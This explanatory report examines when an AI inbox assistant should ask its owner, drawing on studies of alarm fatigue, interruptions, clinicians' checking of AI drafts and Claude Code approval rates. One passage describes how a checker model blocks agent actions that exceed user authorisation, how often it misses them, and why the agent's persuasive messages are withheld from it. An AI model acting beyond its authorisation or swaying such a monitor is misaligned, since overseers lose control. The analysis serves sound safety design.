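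Researchers distinguish compliance, which is acting when an alarm goes off, from reliance, which is not acting when it stays silent. The inbox's owner complies by dealing with the assistant's requests and relies on it by leaving the rest of the mail unread. Schuler combined 22 studies and found that compliance rose about seven percentage points for every ten-point rise in precision, the share of alarms that were right. Reliance rose about nine points for every ten-point rise in the share of silences that were right.

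On these figures, needless requests should mainly make the owner slower to answer, and missed escalations should mainly send the owner back to reading the inbox. But some experiments found that false alarms had both effects. In one by Dixon and colleagues (2007), which Schuler describes, an alarm prone to misses reduced only reliance, whereas one prone to false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance. People using the alarm prone to false alarms did worse on their other task than people with no alarm. Wickens and Colcombe, by contrast, found that student pilots did better with an aid that gave four false alarms for every miss than with one that made both errors equally often. The difference may be partly because Dixon's alarms were right only 60% of the time, while the pilots' aid with more false alarms was right 75% of the time.

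The owner of an inbox sees every needless request but few of the misses. They may therefore keep relying on the assistant too much until they discover a miss, such as the supplier's email in the accounts folder.

A person who can check an alarm is less likely to ignore it. In four experiments by Manzey and colleagues (2014), which Schuler also summarises, people ran a simulated chemical plant with alarms whose precision (the share that were real) ranged from 10% to 90%. When participants couldn't check whether an alarm was real, they ignored many of the low-precision ones. They ignored far fewer when they could check, even if checking took more effort, but a heavier workload made them ignore alarms again. Letting the person check is another reason to show the old and new account numbers in the request.

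### What an interruption costs

In *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, Iqbal and Horvitz (2007) measured how long people took to return to their work after an alert. They recorded which programs 27 Microsoft employees used over two weeks, for a total of 2,267 hours. On average, each person received about four email alerts and three instant-message alerts an hour.

After 41% of the email alerts, people switched to their email within 15 seconds. They then spent an average of nine and a half minutes on email and whatever else caught their attention. After going back to one of the programs they had left, they needed another 16 and a half minutes to fully resume the earlier task. After 27% of alerts of both kinds, they took more than two hours to return to the window they had been using. In interviews, they seemed largely unaware of how long these diversions lasted.

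At the same rates, the inbox assistant's 12 requests a day would cause about five immediate interruptions, and the owner would take a total of about two hours to get fully back to work. Cutting the false alarm rate to 1% would reduce that total to about 40 minutes. Both figures probably overstate the lost time, because people did useful things during the diversions and the averages include some very long absences. The study also had no comparison group without alerts, and everyone interviewed said they often checked their email unprompted.

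The timing of interruptions matters as well as their number. In a laboratory experiment by Adamczyk and Bailey (2004), interruptions at random moments made people feel more frustrated and pressed for time than having none. According to Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues in *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being*, interruptions between tasks avoided these effects. People also look for stopping points themselves. Iqbal and Horvitz found that people completed paragraphs at a much higher rate between an alert and the switch to email. A request that appears without a sound or a pop-up gives the owner time to reach a stopping point.

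An assistant could detect breaks by watching windows and keystrokes, as the Microsoft study did, but few owners would want that much monitoring. The assistant can already read the calendar, where the end of a meeting is a cruder sign of a break.

Fitz and colleagues (2019) tested whether delivering notifications in batches helps. They randomly assigned 237 smartphone users in India to receive notifications as usual, every hour, three times a day, or not at all. The trial lasted two weeks, after a week of normal use. Participants could still open any app to look for messages.

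The group with three batches a day reported less stress, better concentration and higher productivity than the group with normal notifications. (The paper's abstract also lists "lower productivity" for the three-batch group, but its table shows an increase.) These differences were moderate, roughly half a standard deviation. Hourly batches made almost no difference, except that people felt less interrupted. People who received no notifications were more anxious than the normal group and concentrated no better. The three-batch group also worried more about missing something important.

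These results count against both an assistant that reports after every half-hourly run and one that almost never reports. But 31% of those who began the trial didn't complete enough surveys to be included, and the trial tested many outcomes without correcting for multiple comparisons, so a few of the differences may be due to chance. The app also delayed urgent and trivial notifications alike, whereas an inbox assistant could treat them differently.

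### Interrupt, hold, digest or drop

For each email, an assistant can choose among four routes. It can interrupt the owner now, hold the request for the next break, list it in a daily digest, or drop it, which leaves the email in the inbox without a notice. The best route is the one with the lowest expected cost:

expected cost = attention used + chance that the email matters × loss from hearing late or not at all.

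Suppose the owner loses 10 minutes to each interruption, which is roughly what Iqbal and Horvitz's figures give if only the immediate responses count. Reading and answering a request during a break takes two minutes, and reading a line in the digest takes 12 seconds, or 0.2 minutes. Suppose the owner overlooks one digest line in ten.

The supplier's email arrives on Tuesday at ten, and the next payment goes out on Friday at noon. A fixed rule keeps the old account in the record until the owner confirms the change. If the change is genuine and nobody confirms it by Friday, the payment will go to a closed account and take two hours to sort out. The assistant estimates a 50% chance that the change is genuine, so the expected loss from never telling the owner is 60 minutes. The digest comes out at five each afternoon, which leaves the owner time to phone the supplier on Wednesday. However, there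 is a 10% chance that the owner overlooks the line in the digest, which adds six minutes to the expected loss.

| Expected cost in minutes | Interrupt | Hold | Digest | Drop | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank details, Tuesday 10:00 | 10 | 2 | 6.2 | 60 | Hold |
| Bank details, Friday 11:30, next break at 12:30 | 10 | 62 | 60.2 | 60 | Interrupt |
| Ordinary newsletter | 10 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.05 | Drop |
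| Newsletter about a subscription that ends next week | 10 | 2 | 0.5 | 3 | Digest |

The ordinary newsletter has a 1% chance of containing something the owner would spend five minutes regretting, so even 12 seconds spent reading about it in the digest is too much. For the subscription, the assistant estimates a 10% chance that the owner wants to keep it and would need half an hour to restore it.

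On Tuesday, the email about bank details is important but not urgent, largely because the fixed rule makes it safe to wait. If a colleague had received the same email and could pay the new account at once, every hour might matter, and the assistant should interrupt.

A held request also needs a latest delivery time in case no break comes. The assistant can set this time by working backwards from the deadline. If the owner needs an hour to reach the supplier before Friday's payment, the assistant should interrupt by 11:00 at the latest. The request that arrived at 11:30 left too little time. At night, the assistant can apply the same rule and let nearly everything wait until morning.

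The digest can go to someone other than the owner. Van der Sijs and colleagues suggest that a pharmacist or nurse could check some of the less specific drug alerts once a day, so that these alerts never interrupt the doctor. In a firm, a colleague in accounts who is allowed to see the emails could receive the daily list of invoices that look slightly odd.

### A daily budget and the bad day

An assistant can make more requests than its owner will read, even if each one is sensible on its own. One way to prevent this is a daily limit of, say, five requests, with everything else going in the digest. The assistant ranks possible requests by the expected loss each would avoid. On Tuesday, the request about the bank details would rank high, with an expected loss of 60 minutes, and the one about the subscription would rank low, with three minutes.

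The emails arrive throughout the day, so the assistant can't rank them all before it sends any. It can use emails from recent weeks to set a cut-off that about four a day exceed, and keep the fifth place in the daily budget for an emergency. The assistant should treat the budget as a maximum, so if nothing important arrives on Sunday, it shouldn't send newsletters to fill the places.

A budget fails when too many things go wrong at once. If important emails arrived independently of one another, at an average of two a day, more than five would arrive on about six days a year. Such days are probably more common in practice, because one event can produce several important emails. For example, a cancelled flight may require a new hotel, an apology to a client and a decision about tomorrow's meeting. A strict limit would then withhold requests on the day the owner most needs them. A fraudster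 could also use up the limit by sending five alarming messages in the morning, then send the false bank details in the afternoon.

The assistant can save some of the budget by combining related emails into one request, such as a single message about the cancelled flight and its consequences. Instead of a fixed limit, it could require a larger expected loss to justify each further request, similar to the λ in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, so that it could still ask when the expected loss was large enough. Changes to bank details should not count towards the budget, since the owner has already decided to hear about every one. The assistant should put whatever it holds back at the top of the digest, with a note that the budget had run out.

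### Learning from dismissals

The owner's responses should help the assistant choose better requests. At first, it has few responses to learn from, and early mistakes may lead an owner who finds it intrusive to ignore it or switch it off. To address this, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, train an assistant on simulated conversations with 1,000 invented people before its owner starts using it. The assistant then adapts to the owner's feedback. The training covers five kinds of preference, including timing, which subjects matter, and how much the assistant may do alone.

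In a study of 34 people, participants reported more satisfaction and trust as the assistant adapted to them. But they responded to prepared scenarios, so the study doesn't show how well the assistant would handle their own mail. The five categories could still help the assistant interpret dismissals. If the owner can choose between "not now" and "never about this", the assistant won't mistake a badly timed request for an unwanted one.

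A harder problem is that the assistant sees dismissals only for requests it has made. Suppose it starts with no opinion about whether its owner wants to be asked about supplier emails, and represents this as one imaginary "yes" and one imaginary "no". It stops asking when the estimated share of "yes" answers falls below 20%. After four dismissals in a row, the estimate is one in six, or 17%, so it stops. An owner who wants 40% of these requests has a 13% chance of dismissing the first four. The assistant would then never ask that owner about a supplier email again, so it would never get an answer that corrected its estimate. Other sequences of answers would also make it stop, so the chance of this happening is higher than 13%.

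The usual remedy is for the assistant to ask occasionally about emails it would otherwise leave out. It should put these requests in the digest, where they take little of the person's attention. It should choose the emails at random, but mostly from those that only just missed the threshold or belong to a risky category. Emails that matter are so rare that a random sample of the whole inbox would provide almost no information. At 95% recall, only about one in 1,900 of the omitted emails was left out by mistake, so checking one at random each day would find a mistake about every five years.

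The assistant then has to reweight the answers, because it was more likely to ask about some emails than others. Suppose that over several months, 40 supplier emails pass the threshold and another 30 fall just below it. The assistant asks about all 40 that pass, and the owner wanted 20 of these requests. It also picks ten of the other 30 at random for the digest, and the owner says that one should have been a request. Each of the 30 had a one-in-three chance of being picked, so the assistant should count that one email as three. It should estimate that the owner wants to hear about 23 of the 70 emails, or 33%. If it pooled the answers without reweighting, it would get 21 out of 50, or 42%.

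Reweighting can't help with emails that had no chance of being selected, because there are no answers to reweight. It is also unreliable when the chance was tiny, because a single answer then stands for hundreds of emails. The assistant needs to record the chance of selection each time, or it can't calculate the weights later. Exploration should only add requests, because withholding a warning about bank details to see what happens, for example, would risk the owner's money.

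Developers may also want to combine many users' dismissals and switch off the alerts that people reject most. *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2008) found this problematic even within one hospital. Doctors differed in their knowledge of drugs and departments differed in how closely they monitored patients, so an alert that was useless to a specialist could still help someone else. The 2006 review suggests the narrower method of letting the doctor suppress an interaction alert for a patient who has already taken the combination without problems. The inbox's owner could likewise silence one shop's delivery notices without silencing every message about a delivery.

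### Reusing past answers

An assistant can avoid some requests by reusing the owner's earlier answers. UiPath, which sells office automation software, offers this as an optional feature. UiPath's *Escalations and Agent Memory* (2025) explains that the software stores each question the agent escalated to a person, along with the person's answer and supporting context. When the agent has a new question, the software searches for an old one with a similar meaning. If the two are very similar, it can reuse the old answer automatically.

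The stored question can be at most 80 characters, and the software deletes each entry after three months. Once someone has enabled the feature, the software stores escalations by default, but the person who answers can choose not to store a particular answer.

This would work well for some of the nine needless requests in the inbox example. If the owner has said that parcel notices can wait, the assistant shouldn't ask again on Thursday. But it would be dangerous for the supplier's email. "Supplier has sent new bank details by email. Update the payment record?" is 71 characters long, which leaves no room for the account number or the sender's address. Suppose the owner phones the supplier in October, confirms the change and answers yes. If a fraudster sends a different account number in November, the assistant's question will be identical, so matching on meaning would return October's yes.

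Similar wording is therefore poor evidence that an old answer still applies. The assistant should also compare the facts the answer depended on, and ask again if any have changed. For the bank details, these facts include the supplier, the sender's address, the account number and the owner's phone call, which nobody has repeated in November.

A single expiry period doesn't suit every answer either. "Never tell me about this newsletter" is a preference that may hold for years, until the owner changes it. "I'm not travelling this autumn" is a fact that will be out of date by winter, possibly before the three months are up. "Yes, update the record" is permission for one action, so it should expire as soon as the assistant has updated the record.

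Reusing an answer also repeats any mistake in it. If the owner taps "approve" without reading the request, the assistant may repeat that decision for three months without giving the owner another chance to catch the mistake. The daily digest could list every decision that relied on an old answer, with the date of the answer and a button to withdraw it.

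## Whether the person who is asked catches the error

Asking the owner helps only if the owner's answer is better than the assistant's proposal. If the proposal was right, waiting for approval only delays it. If it was wrong, the benefit depends on the reviewer miss rate, which is the share of wrong proposals that the person reviewing them approves. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's threshold formula assumes that this rate is zero.

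Some of the best measurements come from medicine, where software already drafts notes and letters without a prompt and a clinician has to check each draft before it takes effect.

### From the consultation to the signed note

An ambient scribe is a program that listens to a medical consultation and writes the note for the patient's record. *Impact of artificial intelligence on electronic health record-related burnouts among healthcare professionals*, a systematic review, describes such tools as working in the background without active input. A microphone records the conversation, speech recognition turns the recording into text, and a language model condenses the text under standard headings for the patient's account, the findings, the assessment and the plan. The clinician reads, edits and signs the draft, and is then responsible for the note, including any mistakes the scribe made.

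Checking should be easier for a clinician than for the inbox's owner. The clinician was in the room and can compare the note with what they remember, whereas the owner may not have read the supplier's email.

Lukac, Turner and colleagues randomly assigned 238 doctors to use one of two AI scribes, Nabla or Microsoft's DAX, or to write notes as usual (*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, 2025). Over two months, doctors with Nabla cut their average writing time by 41 seconds, to 3 minutes 49 seconds a note, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. Doctors without a scribe also became 18 seconds faster, so Nabla's net saving was about 23 seconds. DAX saved no significant time. Doctors used the scribes in only about three visits out of ten, which may have diluted the effect.

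RheumNow also reports modest savings, from a comparison of more than 1,800 scribe users with 6,770 colleagues. The pooled estimate in *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* is uncertain enough that there may be no saving at all. The evidence that scribes make doctors' work feel lighter is somewhat stronger. Doctors in the UCLA trial reported less burnout and a lower workload, and two further randomised trials in *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States* found similar reductions.

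When a scribe saves little time, doctors can't check its drafts much more carefully without losing the saving. A scribe saves the time a doctor would have spent writing, minus the time spent reading and correcting the draft. If the net saving is 23 seconds, a doctor who checks for another half-minute spends more time than they would have without the scribe.

### Omissions and inventions

Doctors in the UCLA trial said clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", but they could report only the ones they had noticed. Draper, Cox and colleagues avoided this problem in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (2025). They had actors perform eight consultations, gave the recordings to seven commercial scribes, and compared each note with a checked transcript. Four doctors then rated how serious the errors were.

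An omission is something relevant that came up in the consultation but is missing from the note, such as a family history of disease. An invention, which researchers call a hallucination, is something in the note that nobody said. One scribe, for example, recorded a non-smoker as a pipe smoker.

Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, asked 31 doctors to rate 356 drafts from their own clinics. The doctors had volunteered to try an AI scribe.

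| | Omissions | Inventions |
|---|---|---|
| Draper and colleagues: share of all errors | 83.8% | 7.8% |
| Draper and colleagues: share of these rated serious | 5.3% | 18.8% |
| Taylor and colleagues: share of notes affected | 18% | 11.5% |
| Taylor and colleagues: share of these rated serious | 11% | 22% |

In both studies, omissions were more common than inventions, but a larger share of the inventions were serious. Omissions still made up 60% of the serious errors that Draper and colleagues counted, because there were so many of them. In Taylor and colleagues' study, 5.3% of the notes contained an error that could have caused serious harm if nobody corrected it. One draft included an instruction for a patient with ankle pain to start taking aspirin, which was not the plan. Another left out a patient's weight loss and fatigue.

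The two studies probably differ on omissions because they used different methods to find them. Comparing a note with a transcript reveals everything that is missing, including details a doctor might reasonably leave out, while a doctor who relies on memory can list only the gaps they notice. Neither study shows how many errors doctors make when they write notes themselves, although MDLinx's *AI scribes hit the ‘modest savings’ chapter* reports on a separate study in which human-written notes were better.

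Reviewers can catch an AI scribe's inventions more easily than its omissions, because inventions are on the page and some are absurd. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a cardiology clinic where a scribe turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into "plantenzorg", Dutch for plant care. A cardiologist reading quickly could more easily miss another of the scribe's lines, "Advice: continue chemotherapy". To notice an omission, the clinician has to remember what should be there.

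Even a careful reviewer can't catch some errors. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on simulated consultations in which an interpreter made 20 mistakes. One scribe carried 11 of them into its notes and the other carried 12. Of the ten mistakes in translating the patient's words, the scribes carried over eight and ten. A doctor who needs an interpreter has no way to compare the note with what the patient said. The inbox's owner is in much the same position if a request contains only the assistant's summary of an email.

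It is hard to tell from edits how well clinicians check. Doctors in Taylor and colleagues' pilot left 14.9% of notes unedited, but 68% of the rated notes had nothing wrong with them, so many of those doctors may have read the draft and found nothing to fix. Editing habits also vary widely. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, 41% of 141 British general practitioners who use scribes said they correct nearly all their notes, and 16% said they correct a tenth or fewer. To measure what share of errors clinicians miss, researchers have to know where the errors are, and the simplest way is to plant them.

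### Drafted replies with planted errors

Some hospitals also use AI to draft replies to patients' messages. This is closer to the inbox assistant, because an incoming message starts the work. At one large New York health system, the software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that received no response. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) notes that this added to what staff had to review.

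Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how well doctors check such drafts. As PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes, they showed 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages, each with a drafted reply, and asked the doctors to edit the replies before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained serious errors:

- a misspelt medication name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
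- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error. On average, a doctor missed the error in two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. That is at most nine doctors per draft, so at least four others edited it but left the error in. An edit therefore doesn't prove that the person checked the content.

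Of the 20 doctors, 18 still said they trusted the AI's performance, and 15 thought the drafts were safe to use.

This was a small simulation with no real patients, and because all the doctors worked from drafts, it can't show how many would have overlooked the blood clot when writing the reply themselves. Clinicians also seem more critical of drafts in real pilots. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and reports that clinicians used few of the drafts and needed to edit nearly all of those they used. A Dartmouth analysis of more than 146,000 conversations found that drafts often missed the clinical context, according to Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026). But Biro and colleagues measured whether doctors find the mistake in a draft that reads well, which is different from discarding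 an unhelpful one.

### Automation bias

Automation bias can lead even experts to rely too much on a machine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

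| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms for which the suggestion was wrong. They had the image and the training to read it, so a lack of information or skill doesn't explain the result.

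The suggestions were wrong 30% of the time in the main part of this experiment. A better tool would make fewer errors, but people might miss a larger share of them. Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors in their study became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. If so, improving the assistant will raise the reviewer miss rate, and a rate measured on an older model may be too low for a more accurate new one.

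### What Claude Code's users approve

Much larger numbers exist for coding agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, originally asked by default before running a command or changing a file, but users could let it run without asking.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how this varies with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions behind them approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also became more common, rising from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users. (A turn runs from when Claude starts work until it stops.)

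Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users change how they supervise, letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more intervention. Not every interruption catches an error. Users supplied missing technical context or corrections in about a third of interruptions, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

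Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, especially on complex tasks. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It stopped to clarify a vague request 13% of the time and to seek approval 11% of the time. A user can approve a command without reading it, but has to read at least something to choose between two approaches.

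All these people had given the agent a task and could watch it work. An owner who wakes up to a request from a 3 a.m. run, however, first has to work out what it is about. Anthropic did find customers using its models to monitor email and alert people to urgent business messages, but the approval figures come only from Claude Code.

Users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. A high approval rate doesn't show carelessness by itself. If 97% of the commands are fine, a perfect reviewer approves 97% of them. Write *e* for the share of proposals that are wrong and *m* for the reviewer miss rate. If the reviewer never refuses a good proposal, then

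approval rate = 1 − *e*(1 − *m*).

A perfect reviewer would approve 97% of proposals if 3% were bad. A reviewer who missed half of the bad proposals would have the same approval rate if 6% were bad, as would one who missed 70% of them if 10% were bad.

To measure the miss rate, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers refused it, so the miss rate was 86%. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, as one would expect if needless requests wear people down.

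Anthropic had an interest in this result, which it published to justify replacing these prompts with an automated check. The testers also worked in a test environment, with nothing of their own at risk. People guarding their own files or money may well do better. But the result is in the same direction as those of the medical studies, and even a miss rate far below 86% would affect when an assistant should ask.

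### The threshold with an imperfect reviewer

If a proposal is right with probability *p*, the average costs are:

- Acting alone: (1 − *p*) × error cost
- Asking: labour cost + (1 − *p*) × *m* × error cost

The second line includes the wrong proposals that the reviewer lets through. Asking is cheaper when

labour cost < (1 − *p*) × (1 − *m*) × error cost,

which gives

escalation threshold = 1 − labour cost / ((1 − *m*) × error cost).

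With *m* = 0, this is DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's formula. As the miss rate rises, the threshold falls:

| Reviewer miss rate | Error as bad as 4 questions | As bad as 20 | As bad as 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 95% | 99% |
| 50% | 50% | 90% | 98% |
| 70% | 17% | 83% | 97% |
| 86% | Never ask | 64% | 93% |

At a cost ratio of 4, asking a reviewer who misses 70% of errors is worthwhile only if the proposal is less than 17% likely to be right. Once the reviewer misses 75%, asking is never worthwhile. When errors are serious, the miss rate affects the threshold much less, because the benefit of catching even one error in seven outweighs the burden of asking.

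Shaikh's threshold also allows for an unreliable helper, but with the helper's chance of being right held fixed. A reviewer who sees the proposal before answering is right more often when the proposal is right. The reviewer's overall chance of being right is 1 − (1 − *p*)*m*, and substituting this into Shaikh's formula gives the same condition as above.

The miss rate isn't constant. It probably varies with the kind of error, because a reader will spot "plant care" in a medication list sooner than a missing symptom. It may also be highest for the proposals that matter most, since a fraudulent email that misleads the assistant may mislead the owner too. Reviewers also sometimes refuse good proposals, which makes asking even less attractive. An owner using the formula should estimate separate miss rates for payments, replies and calendar changes.

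### Blocking the action or improving the request

It would be a mistake to conclude from a falling threshold that the assistant should simply act alone more often. The formula compares asking with acting and leaves out other options. Suppose a proposal is 60% likely to be right. The table shows the average cost of four ways to handle it, measured in ordinary questions:

| | Error as bad as 4 questions | As bad as 100 |
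|---|---|---|
| Act alone | 1.6 | 40 |
| Ask, with a 70% miss rate | 2.1 | 29 |
| Ask with a request that takes twice as long to answer and cuts the miss rate to 30% | 2.5 | 14 |
| Block the action, if a needless block is as bad as 1 question | 0.6 | 0.6 |

For the less harmful error, blocking the action works best, followed by acting alone, and both kinds of request do worse. For the more harmful error, the longer request is half as bad overall as the quick one. Blocking is better still, as long as a needless block is less bad than about 23 questions.

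In March, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced a mode in which a second model checks potentially damaging actions before they run and can block them. If it blocks one, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software asks the user. If there is no screen to ask on, as may happen in a background run, the software ends the run instead.

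A mistaken block usually does little harm because it requires only a second attempt. In Anthropic's tests on 10,000 real actions by its employees, the checker blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It also missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic says that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action.

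The checker caught far more of the planted commands than the testers did, blocking 937 of the 1,053. A second check adds little when it misses the same cases as the first. Asking a tester as well would have raised the total only to 943, because the testers also missed 110 of the 116 commands that the checker missed.

For the supplier's email, an inbox assistant could leave the record unchanged, file the email, and draft a note reminding the owner to phone. The conference invitation needs the owner's decision before the deadline, so the quality of the assistant's request matters more.

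### What to put in a request

A person deciding on an action needs to know what the assistant proposes to do, what evidence it has, what it is unsure about, what nobody could undo afterwards, and what will happen if they don't answer. A poor request about the supplier's email leaves out nearly all of this:

> Harlow Supplies has changed banks. Update the payment record?
>
> Approve / Dismiss

It presents the email's claim as a fact, so the owner has no reason to suspect fraud. It doesn't mention that money is about to leave the firm, and "Dismiss" could mean either "no" or "not now". A better version would be:

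> Proposed change: replace the account for Harlow Supplies ending 4471 with one ending 9028.
>
> Evidence: one email, received on Tuesday at 9:52. The sender's address contains a hyphen that the address on file doesn't have. No earlier email mentions a new bank.
>
> Doubt: Harlow may not have sent it. To find out, phone the number in the existing record, not the one in the email.
>
> Can't be undone: the next payment, €6,200, goes out on Friday at noon. The bank may be unable to recover it.
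>
> Without an answer: the old account stays in place. If Harlow has closed it, Friday's payment will fail. A reminder will follow on Thursday at 3 p.m.
>
> Harlow confirmed this by phone / Keep the old account / Remind me tomorrow

The first button makes the owner confirm that they made the call, not just that the change looks reasonable. The software should copy the account numbers and addresses directly from the email and the old record, because a model retyping them could get one wrong or miss the hyphen.

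The request also contains no argument for approving the change, which departs a little from AWS's advice to show reviewers the agent's reasoning. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its automated checker, in case the agent persuades it to make a bad decision. The checker receives only what the user wrote and what the agent is trying to do. When Anthropic added the agent's messages and the results of its earlier steps, the checker did worse on actions that overstepped the user's wishes. People may react differently from a model, but "this is safe because you approved a similar change in May" could easily persuade a busy owner. The assistant's sources and doubts are more useful to the owner than its argument for approval.

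The longer request takes perhaps half a minute to read, and the phone call takes longer, which is too much for a message like "Thanks, got it". The assistant should send the owner the longer request only when an error would do serious harm, and a line or two otherwise.

Some evidence suggests that people treat different kinds of request differently. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of permission prompts, but Anthropic reports that they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. A plan covers the whole task and arrives before the work starts, so users may find it easier to judge than one command among dozens. This isn't a controlled comparison, though. Users can reject a plan for reasons of taste, and plans may be wrong more often than commands. Manzey's chemical plant experiments are a better test of whether being able to check makes a difference, because people ignored far fewer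 unreliable alarms when they could check them.

Neither result shows that the longer request would cut the owner's miss rate from 70% to 30%, and the planted-error studies give some reason to doubt that it would. Anthropic's testers could see the dangerous command in the prompt, and the doctors in Biro and colleagues' study had the patient's message as well as the draft, but most of them still missed the error.

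A stricter design could replace the "approve" button with a box where the owner types the last four digits of the new account number, as the supplier reads them out over the phone. The request would leave out the number itself, and the software would refuse the change if the digits didn't match the email. An owner in a hurry could still copy the digits from the email, but that takes more effort than tapping a button, and the owner would know they were skipping the call.

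## Errors that never reach a person

A reviewer who approves a fraudulent payment has at least seen it, but an error that never reaches a person may go undiscovered until, say, a supplier asks the owner why nobody has paid. People rarely record these errors, because they would have to notice them first. One of the few detailed records comes from an independent researcher who built and runs a personal assistant.

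### Eight weeks with one assistant

Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, describes an assistant built on OpenClaw that ran about 40 scheduled jobs on one Mac. The jobs included an evening digest, a weekly review and a nightly search for connections in the owner's notes, and the assistant sent the results by chat. Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something failed while every automated check reported that all was well. The silences lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. (The paper also describes a nine-hour outage, so the lower figure isn't exact.)

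| What went wrong | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The computer or chat app behaved unexpectedly | 1 | A chat app folded messages longer than about 4,000 characters |
| The code relied on a false assumption | 4 | A program looked for a file in three places, all wrong, and ran without its filter for five days |
| Software discarded an error or its cause | 5 | The owner saw only "502: Bad Gateway" for two days, when a free quota had run out |
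| The system turned an error into false content | 4 | A digest announced a software release that never happened |
| Someone forgot a step, or a diagnostic tool failed | 8 | A new daily job never ran because nobody had put it in the schedule |

The system had 4,286 unit tests, which check whether individual pieces of code work, and 827 further checks on its rules and settings. Yet Wu estimates that a person reading the assistant's output discovered about 70% of the failures, by noticing, for example, that a digest looked shallow or that the previous day's analysis hadn't arrived. Wu then set aside half an hour a week to read the output as an ordinary user would, and kept finding more problems this way than the automated checks did.

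For 15 of the incidents, Wu also asked whether the checks already in place could have prevented them. None could have, although they would have given partial warning of two. In 12 cases, nobody had thought to check for that kind of failure. The checks Wu added afterwards at least partly prevent 13 of the 15 from happening again.

### How an encoding error became news

One of these failures began with a single broken character and ended with a report of an event that never took place:

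1. Some text the assistant had collected from the web contained an invalid character code.
2. During the nightly search through about 290 notes, the software tried to write this text into a request to a language model. The character stopped it halfway, so it sent an incomplete request.
3. The program that passes requests to the model couldn't read the incomplete one and returned "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
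4. A logging function printed this error to the channel that carried the model's findings. The next script therefore saved the error message as if it were a finding.
5. A second call to a model read the saved findings and looked for a common theme. It wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". (Hugging Face is a website where developers share AI models.)
6. The assistant sent the analysis to its owner as a routine digest.

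Wu explains that trouble at a platform was the most likely explanation for a collection of error codes. The most important repair was adding ">&2" to the logging command, which sends its messages to a separate error channel that the next script doesn't read.

Removing the broken character would have solved only this case, because another error would eventually have reached the log. Separating the log from the findings keeps all such errors away from the model. According to Wu, whenever a failure came back, only its immediate cause had been fixed.

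If the job had crashed, the owner might have wondered where the digest was, but the false digest gave them no reason to check. In the inbox example, the same fault could turn a failed mail download into a false report that the morning was quiet.

### How a note muted every reply

The second incident lasted 13 hours and involved no error message. After dealing with an alert, the assistant wrote a note that the task was complete. It saved the note in HEARTBEAT.md, which it treated as a place for notes but which OpenClaw reads as the owner's checklist.

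Because the file was no longer empty, the software began instructing the model to reply HEARTBEAT_OK if nothing needed attention. The model gave this reply whenever the owner wrote to it. Every part of the system worked as its developers intended, but the owner received no answer, because the software removed the token from each reply, as it does after an uneventful run, which left nothing to send.

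Wu's software now intercepts any attempt by the model to write to this file and substitutes a harmless placeholder. The assistant therefore can't update its own checklist, even when the owner asks it to, but this is a minor drawback. The owner in this incident could at least see that the assistant had stopped answering. An inbox assistant is supposed to stay silent about 190 emails a day, so the same fault would look as if no email needed the owner's attention.

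### The limits of one person's records

Wu developed and owns the assistant and is the paper's author. Claude helped build the system, co-wrote the incident reports and drafted the paper under Wu's supervision. Wu and Claude sorted the incidents into the five kinds, and nobody independent repeated the sorting.

The study includes only failures that had already got past the automated checks, so its finding that these checks prevented none of the 15 incidents largely reflects how it selected them. Wu concedes this about the unit tests, and it applies to the other checks too. The checks may have stopped many other failures that never became incidents.

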